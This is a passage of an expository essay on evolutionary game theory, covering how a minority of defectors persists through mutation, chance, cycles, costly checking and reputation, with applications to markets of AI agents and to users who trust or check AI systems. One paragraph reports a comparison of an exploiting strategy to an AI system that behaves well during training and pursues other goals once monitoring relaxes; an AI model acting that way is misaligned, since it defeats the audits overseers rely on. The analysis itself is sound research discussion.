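More recent research has weakened the assumption that sociopaths are a distinct type. *Is it good to be bad?* (Ene, Wong and Salali, 2022) reviews the evidence on psychopathy, a closely related term, and reports a prevalence of about 1–3% and a heritability of 40–60%. Some findings support Mealey: people with more psychopathic traits cooperate less in experimental games and are better at appearing sincere when they deceive. But the traits vary continuously across the population. A diagnosis usually requires 30 out of 40 points on a standard checklist, although some countries use 25. The size of the minority therefore depends partly on the cut-off, and any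 cut-off near the top of a stable distribution would produce a small, steady share.

Ene and colleagues also discuss an explanation in which harsh conditions early in life lead some people to develop psychopathic traits. The traits could then persist at a steady rate because difficult childhoods remain equally common, even if the benefits did not depend on how many other people had the traits. Ene and colleagues find possible trade-offs, for example between fertility and mortality, but do not establish that psychopathic traits are beneficial only when they are rare.

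### Testing whether a minority is stable

*The Upside of Slackers* (Meadows, 2010) reports that about a tenth of yeast strains do not secrete invertase. Because this is a share of strains, and a single population might contain only one strain, it does not show that non-secretors persist as a minority within a population. Even if they stayed at 10% of the same population for years, that would not show that selection was holding them there.

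A better test is to start several populations with different shares of defectors and see whether they converge. The starting shares have to lie on both sides of the suspected equilibrium. If a market seems to be stable at 5% defectors, for example, one could start copies of it at 1% and 50%:

| What determines the defectors' share | Started at 1% | Started at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Defectors always earn more | Rises toward 100% | Rises toward 100% |
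| Selection favours defectors below 5% and cooperators above it | Rises to 5% | Falls to 5% |
| Defectors lose below 30% and win above it | Falls to zero | Rises toward 100% |
| Selection removes defectors, but new ones keep arriving | Rises to 5% through new arrivals | Falls to 5% |

Convergence rules out takeover and the threshold case, but mutation can also produce convergence by steadily adding new defectors, so the experimenter has to block new arrivals or track the descendants of the original defectors. If those descendants increase from 1% because their strategy earns more, selection favours defection when it is rare.

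Two starting points may also be too few, because in a later yeast experiment the initial mix of cooperators and defectors determined whether the population settled into coexistence or collapsed. Some populations may never settle. *The evolution of manipulative cheating* (Liu, West and Wild, 2022) simulated defectors that could manipulate others into cooperating more and victims that could evolve resistance, which sometimes led to continuing cycles.

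When researchers can't set the starting shares of cheaters and cooperators, genetic data may offer indirect evidence. Washington University in St. Louis' *Do cheaters have an evolutionary advantage?* describes a study of social amoebae, single-celled organisms that gather to form a stalk topped with spores. Cells in the stalk die, and some strains cheat by contributing more than their share of cells to the spores. The researchers sequenced 20 strains and examined 140 genes involved in social behaviour. If successful cheating genes had repeatedly swept through the population, the DNA around them should vary unusually little. They found more variation than average, and smaller differences between Texas and Virginia populations than at other genes. Both results suggest that selection has maintained cheating and cooperative variants for a long time, but they don't show what share of the amoebae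 cheat or what stops the cheats from spreading.

Operators of AI agents could test directly whether a minority of defectors can persist. They can start copies of the same market with different shares of defectors, prevent new defectors from entering, and record which agents' strategies the others copy.

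## Defectors that stay rare without being favoured

Defectors may make up 2% of a market's agents month after month, even though they earn less than cooperators no matter how common defectors are. This happens if new defectors arrive as fast as old ones disappear. Biologists call this mutation–selection balance and use it to explain why some harmful genetic variants persist. The average share of defectors can also be low because the market cycles between long periods without defectors and short periods when nearly all agents are defectors.

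### New defectors replace the old ones

Suppose that a defector leaves fewer copies than a cooperator by a fraction s, and that a fraction μ of the cooperators' copies turn out to be defectors. While defectors are rare, selection lowers their share y by about sy in each round and mutation raises it by about μ. The two cancel out when

y = μ/s

If μ is 0.001 and s is 0.05, defectors settle at 2%. In a market of 10,000 agents, that is 200 defectors. Selection removes about ten of them each round, and about ten new ones appear.

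We can't tell how badly defectors do from their share alone. They also settle at 2% if one copy in a hundred goes wrong and defectors leave half as many copies as cooperators. If their disadvantage, s, is only 0.2% and μ is still 0.001, they settle at 50%, so resupplied defectors are rare only if s is much larger than μ. But we can work out the share, μ or s if we know the other two. In 1935 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane estimated the mutation rate behind haemophilia this way, from how common the disease was and how few children affected men had.

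Stopping the supply of new defectors eliminates these defectors. With s at 0.05, their share halves about every 14 rounds and falls from 2% to 0.1% in about 59. Stopping the supply has no effect on a stable minority, because selection maintains it. Deleting all the resupplied defectors at once without stopping the supply has little lasting effect, since their share is back at 1% within 14 rounds.

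Resupply is more dangerous in the threshold case, where defectors do better as they become more common. Suppose their disadvantage is 5% when they are very rare and shrinks steadily to zero at a share of 30%, above which they have the advantage. The balance then depends on the mutation rate like this:

| Share of cooperators' copies that become defectors | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | Defectors settle at 2.2% |
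| 0.3% | Defectors settle at 8.3% |
| 0.4% | Defectors take over |

If the mutation rate is above 0.375%, defectors arrive faster than selection can remove them whenever they make up less than 30% of agents. A market with a steady 8% of defectors could therefore be close to collapse.

### How chance removes a strategy

Without mutation, every finite population eventually contains only one strategy (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Disentangling trust from cooperation*). Given enough time, chance will eliminate one of the strategies in any mixture, and copying cannot bring it back.

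The chance that a single newcomer's strategy ends up taking over the whole population is its fixation probability. If the newcomer does exactly as well as everyone else, this is 1/N in a population of N agents, because each agent is equally likely to be the one whose copies eventually replace all the others. Antal and Scheuring, in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, analyse a model where one agent at a time gains a copy, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and the copy replaces an agent picked at random. If a defector's fitness is always a fraction s below a cooperator's, their formula simplifies to

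fixation probability = (k − 1) / (k^N − 1), where k = 1/(1 − s)

| Defector's disadvantage | Among 10 agents | Among 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 0.58% |
| 5% | 7.9% | 0.031% |
| 10% | 5.9% | 0.0003% |

A 5% disadvantage does little to stop a single defector from taking over a group of ten agents, but in a group of 100 it cuts the defector's chance of doing so from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3,200. Protection therefore depends on both population size and the strength of selection.

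Chance can also eliminate a strategy that does better however common it is. In a large population playing the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a lone defector has a fixation probability of 1 − 3/5, or 40%. In the other 60% of cases, defectors die out while they are still rare.

Even where theory predicts stable coexistence, one strategy eventually disappears, but this can take an extremely long time. Antal and Scheuring found that when a newcomer takes over, the number of replacements it needs usually grows roughly as N ln N, where N is the population size, but grows exponentially with N if each strategy can invade the other. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) gives the same exponential rule for the snowdrift game. Stronger selection also lengthens the wait. In the extreme case, where the strategy with the lower payoff never gains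 ground by chance, the population stays near the mixture forever, according to *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* (2009).

A small minority of defectors can soon die out by chance in a small market. In the snowdrift game with b = 10 and c = 1, a market of 200 agents that starts with ten defectors loses its last one after about 24 generations on average under Antal and Scheuring's copying rule, where a generation is 200 replacements. With 5,000 agents, the average is more than 10,000 generations. If c rises to 5, the equilibrium share of defectors is 33%, and even the market of 200 keeps them for more than 100,000 generations. Defectors are fewer at c = 1, and they also gain less from defecting, so selection does less to restore them when they become rare. A stable minority in a small market may therefore need an occasional new defector to restart it, although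 selection then spreads that defector's behaviour.

### Cycles of cooperation and defection

Tit-for-tat is a strategy for agents that meet the same partner repeatedly. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the partner did in the previous one. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare it with unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection, using the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. They assume that partners meet so often that the first round does not matter, and that tit-for-tat pays a small cost for keeping track of its partner. If this cost is 0.1 per round, the strategy on the left earns these average payoffs:

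| | Against a defector | Against tit-for-tat | Against an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In a population of tit-for-tat players, each earns 2.9. A rare defector earns 1 and disappears, but a rare unconditional cooperator earns 3 and spreads, because it doesn't give up any payoff to monitor partners who never defect. As unconditional cooperators replace tit-for-tat players, fewer players retaliate against defectors. Once unconditional cooperators make up about half of the population, a rare defector earns more than the average, and defectors take over.

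Tit-for-tat can recover from there if it reaches 5% of the population. Above that share, its players gain more from cooperating with one another than they lose by keeping track of defectors. Only mutation can bring it to 5% in a very large population, but chance can do it in a small one.

Mistakes have an effect similar to the cost. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* notes that a single accidental defection can start a long run of retaliation between two tit-for-tat players, whereas unconditional cooperators ignore it. In its example with 100 agents, a single tit-for-tat player among defectors has a 1.3% chance of taking over the population, compared with 1% for a neutral newcomer. If it does take over, unconditional cooperators can easily replace tit-for-tat, and defectors quickly undermine those cooperators.

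Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied unconditional defection, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation in finite populations. In their model, playing tit-for-tat reduces an agent's payoff by c, and each strategy mutates into either of the other two at rate μ. The population cycled from defection to tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation and back to defection. Universal defection is the only state where any agent that switches strategy alone is worse off, yet the population could spend nearly all its time at tit-for-tat.

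We can use the table above to work out how long a small population spends at each stage. Suppose there are 20 agents, Antal and Scheuring's copying rule applies, and mutations are so rare that one strategy has always taken over before the next mutant appears. A neutral mutant would have a 5% chance of taking over.

| Current population | Most successful newcomer | Newcomer's fixation probability | Share of time in this state |
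|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Unconditional cooperator | 7% | 64% |
| Unconditional cooperators | Defector | 44% | 9% |
| Defectors | Tit-for-tat | 15% | 27% |

The population spends the most time at tit-for-tat because newcomers have the most trouble replacing it. Averaged over a long period, 27% of agents are defectors, but at almost any moment the share is either 0% or 100%. Pooling data from many markets also hides this. If 100 markets are at different points in the cycle, about 27 of them consist entirely of defectors, and the pooled figures look like a steady minority of 27%. An auditor can tell the cycle from a steady minority by following each market separately over time.

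The cycle does not depend on chance. Toupo and colleagues found that in infinitely large populations without mutation, defectors take over whenever tit-for-tat has any cost. If players of any one strategy sometimes mutate into any one other, a lasting cycle can occur, but only for some combinations of that cost and the mutation rate. In the case they describe in detail, tit-for-tat players sometimes become unconditional cooperators. If both the cost and the mutation rate are high, defectors eliminate the other strategies. At other values, a lasting cycle or a steady mixture is possible, but a population that starts with too many defectors still ends up consisting only of defectors.

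The swings can also be irregular. In *Chaos and the evolution of cooperation*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) modelled a mixed population whose members used simple strategies based only on the previous round. Cooperation could rise and fall periodically or chaotically. A few months of steady figures from a market with these dynamics would be weak evidence that its share of defectors was stable.

### Where a population spends its time

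If mutation never stops, a finite population never settles into a final state, but over the long run it spends a fixed share of its time in each state. Foster and Young (1990) called a state stochastically stable if the population still spends a substantial share of its time in or near it as the mutation rate approaches zero. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) and Young (1993) used this idea to choose between several stable states, and the economist Sylvain Chassang has since applied it to AI agents.

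They count how many mutations it takes to leave each state. Suppose a market has ten agents, and defecting pays better once at least three of them defect. Each round, every agent adopts the strategy that paid better in the previous round, but with a 1% chance it mutates, meaning it picks the other strategy by mistake. If everyone cooperates, defectors take over only if three or more agents mutate in the same round, which happens about once in 8,800 rounds. If everyone defects, cooperation returns only if eight or more do, which happens less than once in 200 trillion rounds.

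This market can withstand one or two defectors, but over the very long run it spends almost all its time with everyone defecting. Making mistakes rarer delays a takeover by defectors but increases the long-run share of time the market spends with everyone defecting, so universal defection is the stochastically stable state. If defecting were advantageous only once at least eight agents defected, universal cooperation would be the stochastically stable state instead.

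The very long run may be irrelevant for a large market. If 1,000 agents had the same 1% error rate, 300 of them would practically never make the mistake in the same round. A market that started with cooperators would then stay cooperative for as long as anyone operated it, even though universal defection was stochastically stable.

The result also depends on how likely each mutation is. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2012) shows that for two strategies and any finite strength of selection, sufficiently unequal mutation rates can reverse which strategy is more common in the long run. In the example with 20 agents, if defectors turn into tit-for-tat players at only a tenth of the rate of the other mutations, the share of time in which everyone defects rises from 27% to 79%, even though the payoffs are unchanged.

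García and Traulsen also question the choice of three strategies. Two of the three cooperate with their own kind, so a population without selection would spend two-thirds of its time cooperating. They therefore simulated all eight strategies that fix a first move and a response to each of the partner's possible last moves. When every mutation was equally likely, tit-for-tat was the most common strategy over a wide range of selection strengths. When each mutation could change only the first move or one of the two responses, tit-for-tat was the most common over a much smaller range, and unconditional defection overtook it at a much lower strength of selection.

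A defector needs two such changes to become a tit-for-tat player, because it must start cooperating on the first move and after its partner cooperates. A tit-for-tat player needs only one to become an unconditional cooperator. A similar imbalance could arise among AI agents if revising an agent's prompt counts as a mutation, since deleting an instruction to retaliate may be easier than turning a defector into an agent that retaliates but otherwise cooperates.

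## The cost of checking whether a partner is honest

In the cycles of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, unconditional cooperators replace tit-for-tat players because they avoid the effort of keeping track of their partners. That effort is also the basis of the most general argument that a minority of defectors can last. When defectors are rare, a check almost never finds one and is not worth the effort, so agents stop checking. Defectors then do better than cooperators and spread until checking is worthwhile again. This could happen even in ordinary trade, where defectors take over if nobody checks.

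*The evolution of trust and trustworthiness* (Kumar, Capraro and Perc, 2020) simulates a trust game in which agents do not check whether a partner is honest. One agent has a unit of money and can send some of it to a partner. The amount triples on the way, and the partner either returns an agreed fraction or keeps everything. If the sender sends the whole unit and the agreed fraction is half, both end up with 1.5 when the partner repays. If the partner keeps everything, it ends up with 3 and the sender with nothing. Every agent plays both roles, so a strategy specifies whether to trust and whether to repay.

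In a population of 500 agents that met at random, trust disappeared after each agent had about 40 chances to copy another. About 85% of the final population would neither trust nor repay, and the other 15% would repay but not trust. Selection does not maintain this minority. Once nobody trusts, nobody is asked to repay, so the two types earn the same and only chance affects their shares. The figures are averages over 5,000 runs, many of which may have ended with a single type.

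Trust died out no matter how much was sent or what fraction was returned, including on lattices and random networks. Kumar and colleagues found one exception, on networks where a few agents have far more contacts than the rest and agents copy whoever earns the most in total rather than per contact.

If agents can identify every defector at no cost, cooperators deal only with one another and defectors die out. The argument for a lasting minority applies when agents can check their partners but the checks are costly or unreliable.

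### Frank's model of a visible conscience

The economist Robert Frank asked whether a selfish person would be better off with a conscience. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) argued that although a blush can expose a lie and embarrass the liar, being known as a blusher is a great advantage where people need to trust each other. His 1988 book extended the idea to other emotions. According to Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, the book's main proposal is that emotions act as commitment devices: guilt can stop people from cheating even when they calculate that they would gain from it.

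*道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか* (鵜野, 2021) reviews Frank's paper in Japanese and works through its model with numbers. Two people can take on a joint venture that requires trust or a more limited one that does not. In the limited venture, each earns 2, whether they are a cooperator or a defector. The venture that requires trust is a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 2 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator earns 4 while the cooperator earns 1. The two people meet only once, so nobody can punish a defector later.

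Everyone gives off a signal of honesty, such as a facial expression or tone of voice, whose strength varies partly by chance. Cooperators' signals range from 1 to 5 and average 3. Defectors imitate them imperfectly, so their signals range from 0 to 4 and average 2. A signal between 1 and 4 could therefore come from either type. Everyone wants a partner with a strong signal, so people end up paired with others whose signals are about as strong as their own. Cooperators choose the venture that requires trust only if their partner's signal is strong enough, and they accept weaker signals as defectors become rarer.

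If reading signals is free, each type can invade the other:

- When cooperators are very rare, only a signal above 4 is convincing. About 14% of cooperators have one and earn 3 with each other. Everyone else earns 2, so cooperators spread.
- When defectors are very rare, cooperators accept any signal above 1. About 86% of defectors pass this test and earn 4, which brings the defectors' average to about 3.7. Cooperators earn 3, so defectors spread.

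With these numbers, the two types earn the same when about 42% of people are defectors.

Now suppose that reading a partner's signal lowers an agent's payoff by 0.25. A cooperator who trusts a random partner gets 1 instead of 3 if that partner is a defector, a loss of 2. Even a perfect check would therefore be worth only 2y on average, where y is the share of defectors. If y is below 0.25/2, or 12.5%, nobody reads signals and defectors spread, so they could not stay at 5% in this example.

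But 12.5% is only a lower limit. In 鵜野's approximate calculation, defectors settle at 40–50% of the population because many of them look honest enough to pass. If a check always revealed the truth, selection would hold them near 12.5%, since cooperators would check above that share and stop below it. Frank's model therefore explains why defectors might never disappear, and why a small increase in their number would soon reverse, as Carmichael observed. It predicts a small minority only if checking is accurate and costs little.

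The model also assumes that defectors cannot learn to imitate the signal perfectly. If they could, reading the signal would be useless and defectors would take over.

### The inspection game

*Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (Fearon, 2013) studies people who pretend to belong to a social group to gain some benefit. The number of people who pretend and the effort others put into detecting them depend on each other. The inspection game is the simplest model of this feedback, with the agents who check and the agents they check in separate groups.

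In a model market of customers and sellers, a customer can pay k to check whether a seller is cheating. If the seller is cheating, the check saves the customer from a loss of L. (L no longer stands for the defectors' lead.) A cheating seller gains g if the customer does not check and loses f if the customer does. All payoffs are relative to an honest deal without a check.

| | Seller is honest | Seller cheats |
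|---|---|---|
| Customer trusts | Customer 0, seller 0 | Customer −L, seller g |
| Customer checks | Customer −k, seller 0 | Customer −k, seller −f |

If a share y of sellers cheat, a trusting customer loses yL on average, while a customer who checks always pays k. The two options cost the same when

y* = k/L

If a share x of customers check, a cheat gains g with probability 1 − x and loses f with probability x. Cheating breaks even when

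x* = g/(g + f)

With k = 1, L = 20, g = 5 and f = 20, these formulas give 5% defectors and 20% checks. Changing one value at a time has these effects:

| Change | Defectors | Customers who check | Deals with undetected cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 20% | 4% |
| Penalty f rises from 20 to 45 | 5% | 10% | 4.5% |
| Cheat's gain g falls from 5 to 2.5 | 5% | 11% | 4.4% |
| Cost k of a check falls from 1 to 0.2 | 1% | 20% | 0.8% |
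| Customer's loss L rises from 20 to 100 | 1% | 20% | 0.8% |

A harsher penalty does not reduce the equilibrium share of defectors. It makes cheating unprofitable at first, but as defectors become rarer, customers check less, until cheating breaks even again. Customers still lose an average of 1 per deal at equilibrium, because fewer checks let more cheating through. Only a cheaper check or a larger loss from being cheated reduces the share of defectors.

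Small deals are therefore hard to protect. If the most a customer can lose is ten cents and a check costs one cent, 10% of sellers cheat. If the check costs more than ten cents, nobody checks and everyone cheats. Unreliable checks also increase cheating. A check that detects only half of the cheating averts half as much loss on average, so with the original values, the share of defectors doubles from 5% to 10% and the share of customers who check doubles from 20% to 40%.

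Penalties reduce defection if part of the money goes to the customer who caught the defector. If that customer receives 30, checking a defector is worth 50 instead of 20, and the share of defectors falls from 5% to 2%.

A market operator could also check a fixed share of deals, however rare cheating became. With the original values, if the operator checks 25% of deals, cheating loses an average of 1.25 per deal, so defectors die out. The checks cost 0.25 per deal, a quarter of what customers lose at equilibrium. A harsher penalty helps here because fewer checks are needed. But if the operator cut spending on checks whenever they found no cheating, defectors would return.

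### Cycles instead of a steady minority

The formulas give a balance point, but the market may never settle there. In 1980 the economist Reinhard Selten showed that no mixed strategy is evolutionarily stable in a game where players always know which role they have. The replicator equation has the same difficulty, as Hofbauer and Sigmund explain: it circles the balance point without getting any closer. If customers copy successful customers and sellers copy successful sellers, the equations are

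dx/dt = x(1 − x)(yL − k)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(g − x(g + f))

Suppose the market from the original example starts with 5% defectors, but only 10% of customers check. Cheating is profitable, so defectors spread, and checking soon becomes worthwhile too. By the time enough customers check to make cheating unprofitable, defectors have reached 15.6%. They then decline, but checking keeps spreading until defectors are back at 5%, when a third of customers check. Customers then start to give up checking, while defectors keep falling to 0.7%. When fewer than 20% of customers check, defectors start to recover, and the market returns to exactly where it began.

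In the snowdrift game, extra defectors immediately reduce the payoff of every other defector. Here a seller's payoff depends only on how many customers check, so extra defectors don't lower one another's payoffs until customers start checking more, and by then there are too many defectors.

The formulas still give the correct long-run average. Over a full cycle, the share of customers who check returns to its starting value, so the average advantage of checking, yL − k, must be zero, and the average share of defectors must be k/L. An auditor who visited this market only once could find a share of defectors anywhere from 0.7% to 15.6%.

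Several changes would make the market settle:

- Agents sometimes switch strategy at random. If they do so at a rate of 0.01 per unit of time, small swings halve about every two circuits, and the market settles at 4.8% defectors and 21% checks.
- Defectors get in each other's way, for example because they compete for the same trusting customers, so that each gains less as their number rises.
- Agents gradually switch to the best reply to the current mix instead of copying one another.

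If all agents instead update together once per round, the swings grow. This could happen in a market of AI agents if developers released their updates on the same schedule. Large swings are especially risky in small markets. With 100 sellers, a low point of 0.7% is less than one defector, so defectors will often disappear by chance. Customers then have no reason to check, and the next defector to arrive faces no checks.

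### Checking less once a partner has earned trust

Customers who deal repeatedly with the same seller can check closely at first and less often later. Perret and colleagues define trust as this reduction in checking. Their model builds on one that Han, Perret and Powers published in 2021. The trusting strategy starts as tit-for-tat and checks its partner in every round, which lowers its payoff. Once it has seen θ more cooperative moves than defections, it cooperates without checking in most rounds, and the probability of a check in any round is p. If a check reveals a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat permanently.

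Perret and colleagues also included a strategy designed to exploit this trust. It cooperates until the partner trusts it and then always defects. Take an interaction of 50 rounds with θ = 3 and a checking cost of 0.25. Mutual cooperation pays 1 per round, mutual defection pays 0 and exploiting a cooperator pays 1.5. The exploiter earns 0.75 in each of the first three rounds, because it also checks, then 1.5 per round until a check catches it, and nothing after that. Two trusting partners earn 1 in every round, minus the cost of their checks. Average payoffs per round are:

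| Chance of a check once trusted | Rounds in which the exploiter cheats | Exploiter's payoff | Payoff of two trusting partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| 2% | 31 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 1% | 38 | 1.17 | 0.98 |

A rare exploiter does better than the trusting agents around it only if they check with a probability p below about 1.9%. Trusting agents can therefore avoid most of the cost of checking without giving exploiters an advantage. But while exploiters are absent, an agent that checks 1% of the time earns more than one that checks 25% of the time, so selection should favour ever fewer checks until exploiters do better than trusting agents. Perret and colleagues kept θ and p fixed, so their model does not test whether this happens. They suggest letting both evolve in future work.

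With p at 25%, they calculated how common each strategy would be among 100 agents that could also use tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation or unconditional defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, the ranking depended on the cost of a check:

- As checks became more expensive, tit-for-tat declined because it checks in every round.
- At intermediate costs, the trusting strategy was the most common of the five.
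- At high costs, unconditional defection was the most common, although the trusting strategy remained among the leaders over a wide range.
- Unconditional cooperation was almost absent.

Adding the trusting strategy and its exploiter to the other three strategies increased cooperation at every checking cost that Perret and colleagues studied. The calculation assumes that mutations are rare, so each figure is a share of time, not of agents, as in the small population that cycled through tit-for-tat. The results therefore do not show that defectors persist as a minority.

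The effect of more trust also depends on the game. When Perret and colleagues reduced p from 25% to 4%, cooperation fell in the prisoner's dilemma but rose in the snowdrift game. It also rose in the stag hunt, where each player does best by matching the other's move. Checking less often also helps if agents make mistakes, because a trusting agent does not retaliate against accidental defections it never sees. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust increased cooperation most when agents made mistakes in 2–3% of their moves.

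People seem to treat checks similarly. Perret and colleagues cite a repeated trust game experiment in which participants checked less when checking cost them something, and less again in later rounds. They also compare the exploiting strategy to an AI system that behaves well during training and pursues other goals once nobody is monitoring it closely. An audit that stops after early good behavior would miss such a system.

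### Users who trust or check AI systems

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to users and developers of AI. A developer offers either a safe system, which costs more to build, or an unsafe one. Users follow one of five strategies. Some always adopt the system and some never do. The rest start by adopting and checking, and stop adopting when they find that the system is unsafe. Of these, some always check, some check less often after a run of good results, and some check less often after a run of bad results.

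In the main example, a developer gains 4 per round from each user who adopts its system, minus either the 0.5 cost of safety or the 0.1 penalty for an unsafe system. A safe developer therefore earns 3.5 per round from any user who adopts. An unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks, but averages only 0.39 over ten rounds from a user who does, because that user leaves after the first round. If everyone at least tries the system, a developer earns more by being safe once about 11% of users check, so those users can also protect the ones who don't.

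But the users who check bear the cost of this protection. A user gains 4 per round from a safe system and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. If a check costs 0.1, the best checking strategy does better than adopting without checking once about 7% of developers are unsafe. If a check costs 0.5, this threshold rises to about half. The threshold rises about sevenfold for a fivefold increase in cost because a user who keeps checking an unsafe developer keeps incurring the cost.

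Bashir and colleagues started the replicator equation with equal shares of every strategy. When the checking cost was low, nearly all developers soon offered safe systems. At a cost of 0.5, the market cycled: users stopped checking once most systems were safe, developers then switched to unsafe ones, and checking became more common again. At a cost of 1, users stopped adopting systems and developers stayed unsafe. The widespread safety seen at low checking costs may be temporary, because *Trust or Check?* finds that universal adoption of safe systems is stable only if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety.

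This result differs from the inspection game, where a harsher penalty leaves the share of defectors unchanged, because the penalty is triggered differently. In the inspection game, a cheat is penalized only if the customer checks, so customers who check less cancel the effect of a harsher penalty. Bashir and colleagues assume that an unsafe developer is penalized whenever someone adopts its system, even if that user never checks. With a penalty of 1 and a safety cost of 0.5, an unsafe developer loses money however careless its users are. This requires a regulator to detect unsafe systems without relying on users, and the model leaves out the cost of doing so.

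Bashir and colleagues also replaced copying with reinforcement learning, in which each agent learns by trial and error from its own payoffs. They simulated 100 users and 100 developers, each of whom tried a random strategy 1% of the time. Every simulation stabilized, including those at the checking cost where the replicator equation cycled. The random trials kept some careful users in the population, and even a few of these users greatly reduced unsafe developers' profits.

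Developers stayed safe at higher checking costs when agents explored more. When agents chose at random 10% of the time, 56% of developers were still safe at a checking cost of 2. When agents learned four times as fast and explored only 0.1% of the time, all developers became unsafe once a check cost 1. But exploration also produces defectors. A developer that picks one of two options at random 10% of the time will be unsafe in at least 5% of its choices, even if being unsafe never earns it a higher payoff.

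## Reputation and replaceable identities

An agent that checks its partners alone has to repeat checks that others have already made. If agents share what they learn, a defector can lose many later partners after one broken deal. Sharing also protects agents that deal with each other only once and so can't use tit-for-tat to retaliate. But it works only if a bad record stays with the agent that earned it, and a software agent can easily change its name.

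### Helping those who have helped others

Tit-for-tat is a form of direct reciprocity, in which an agent helps a partner that has helped it before. In indirect reciprocity, an agent helps those known to have helped others, and third parties reward it for doing so. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* and *The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) model this with the donation game, in which a donor can give up c of its own payoff to give a recipient a benefit b. Agents called discriminators refuse to help a recipient known to have refused someone else, but help a recipient they know nothing about.

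Let q be the chance that an agent knows its partner's record, and suppose that each agent gives once and receives once per round. In a population of discriminators, everyone helps and earns b − c. A lone defector never pays c, but it receives b only from donors that do not know its record, so it earns (1 − q)b. It does worse than the discriminators if b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to

q > c/b

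With b = 5 and c = 1, agents must know more than 20% of their partners' records. Nowak and Sigmund noted the similarity to Hamilton's rule, under which natural selection favours helping a relative if relatedness exceeds c/b.

This condition applies only to rare defectors. To find out what happens when they are common, we need the payoffs for every pairing. *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* gives them in general form, and for the donation game they become:

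| | Against a discriminator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator earns | b − c | −(1 − q)c |
| Defector earns | (1 − q)b | 0 |

If discriminators make up a share x of the population and defectors make up the rest, discriminators average x(b − c) − (1 − x)(1 − q)c and defectors average x(1 − q)b. The difference is xq(b − c) − (1 − q)c, which is zero when

x* = c(1 − q) / (q(b − c))

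For b = 5, c = 1 and q = 0.5, this threshold is 25%. Discriminators take over if their share starts above it and die out if it starts below. When 5% of agents defect, discriminators get an average payoff of 3.78 and defectors get 2.38. When 80% defect, discriminators get 0.40 and defectors get 0.50.

Reputation in this simple form therefore produces the threshold case rather than a stable minority. Defectors do relatively better as they become more common, because fewer discriminators remain to reward one another for helping. In this example, a share of defectors below 75% cannot last unless new defectors keep arriving.

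The payoff table assumes that a discriminator keeps its good reputation when it refuses a defector. In Nowak and Sigmund's own model, any refusal gives the donor a bad score, so discriminators sometimes refuse one another. If agents interact many times, the share of discriminators needed is then c/(bq):

| Chance of knowing a partner's record | Discriminators needed if refusing a defector is harmless | Discriminators needed if every refusal harms the donor's score |
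|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 80% |
| 50% | 25% | 40% |
| 80% | 6% | 25% |
| 90% | 3% | 22% |

Agents must also interact often enough for a bad score to matter. Nowak and Sigmund calculated that the average number of rounds must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). This threshold is 2.3 rounds in the example with q = 0.5, but it rises to 11 if q falls to 0.24.

If information spreads only through witnesses, agents in larger groups know less about each other's records. In one of Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, about ten randomly chosen agents saw each interaction. On average, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. A public registry could avoid this problem, although agents might stop consulting it if each search reduced their payoff.

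### How defectors return

When there are no defectors, unconditional cooperators earn the same as discriminators and can spread by chance, as Mice can among Retaliators. If discriminators make up a share x of such a population, a rare defector earns b(1 − qx), while everyone else earns b − c. Defectors spread once x falls below c/(bq), or 40% in the example. Until defectors appear, an auditor who measured only how often agents cooperated would find 100% whether x was above or below this threshold. Testing whether agents refuse a partner with a bad record would reveal the difference.

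Unsuccessful defectors can restore this protection. Nowak and Sigmund analysed a version with exactly two rounds, where every record is known after the first. With b = 5 and c = 1, the outcome depends on how many agents are discriminators when defectors arrive:

- Above 40%, defectors immediately decline.
- Between 25% and 40%, defectors spread at first by exploiting unconditional cooperators. As those cooperators become rarer, discriminators gain ground and the defectors die out, leaving more discriminators than before.
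- Below 25%, defectors take over.

Frequent attempts to invade keep returning the population to a safe mix, so defectors succeed only if they arrive rarely enough for the share of discriminators to drift below 25% by chance between attempts. The middle range disappears if each round has a fixed chance of being followed by another. Still, the example suggests that an operator could regularly introduce test defectors so that agents that check records keep an advantage over agents that trust everyone.

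Mistakes can destroy cooperation even when there are no defectors. Suppose that every agent is a discriminator, that all records are known, and that 1% of attempts to help fail. A donor has a good score after a round only if its recipient had a good score and its help succeeded. The share of agents with good scores therefore shrinks by 1% per round and halves in 69 rounds. Knowing fewer records slows the damage, because agents help partners whose records they don't know. If agents know only half of their partners' records, about 98% of them have good scores in the long run.

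Under image scoring, a donor's score depends only on whether it helped. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reports that later theoretical studies found this rule unable to stabilise cooperation once errors occur. Its weakness is that agents lose score for refusing to help defectors.

### Standing and the "leading eight"

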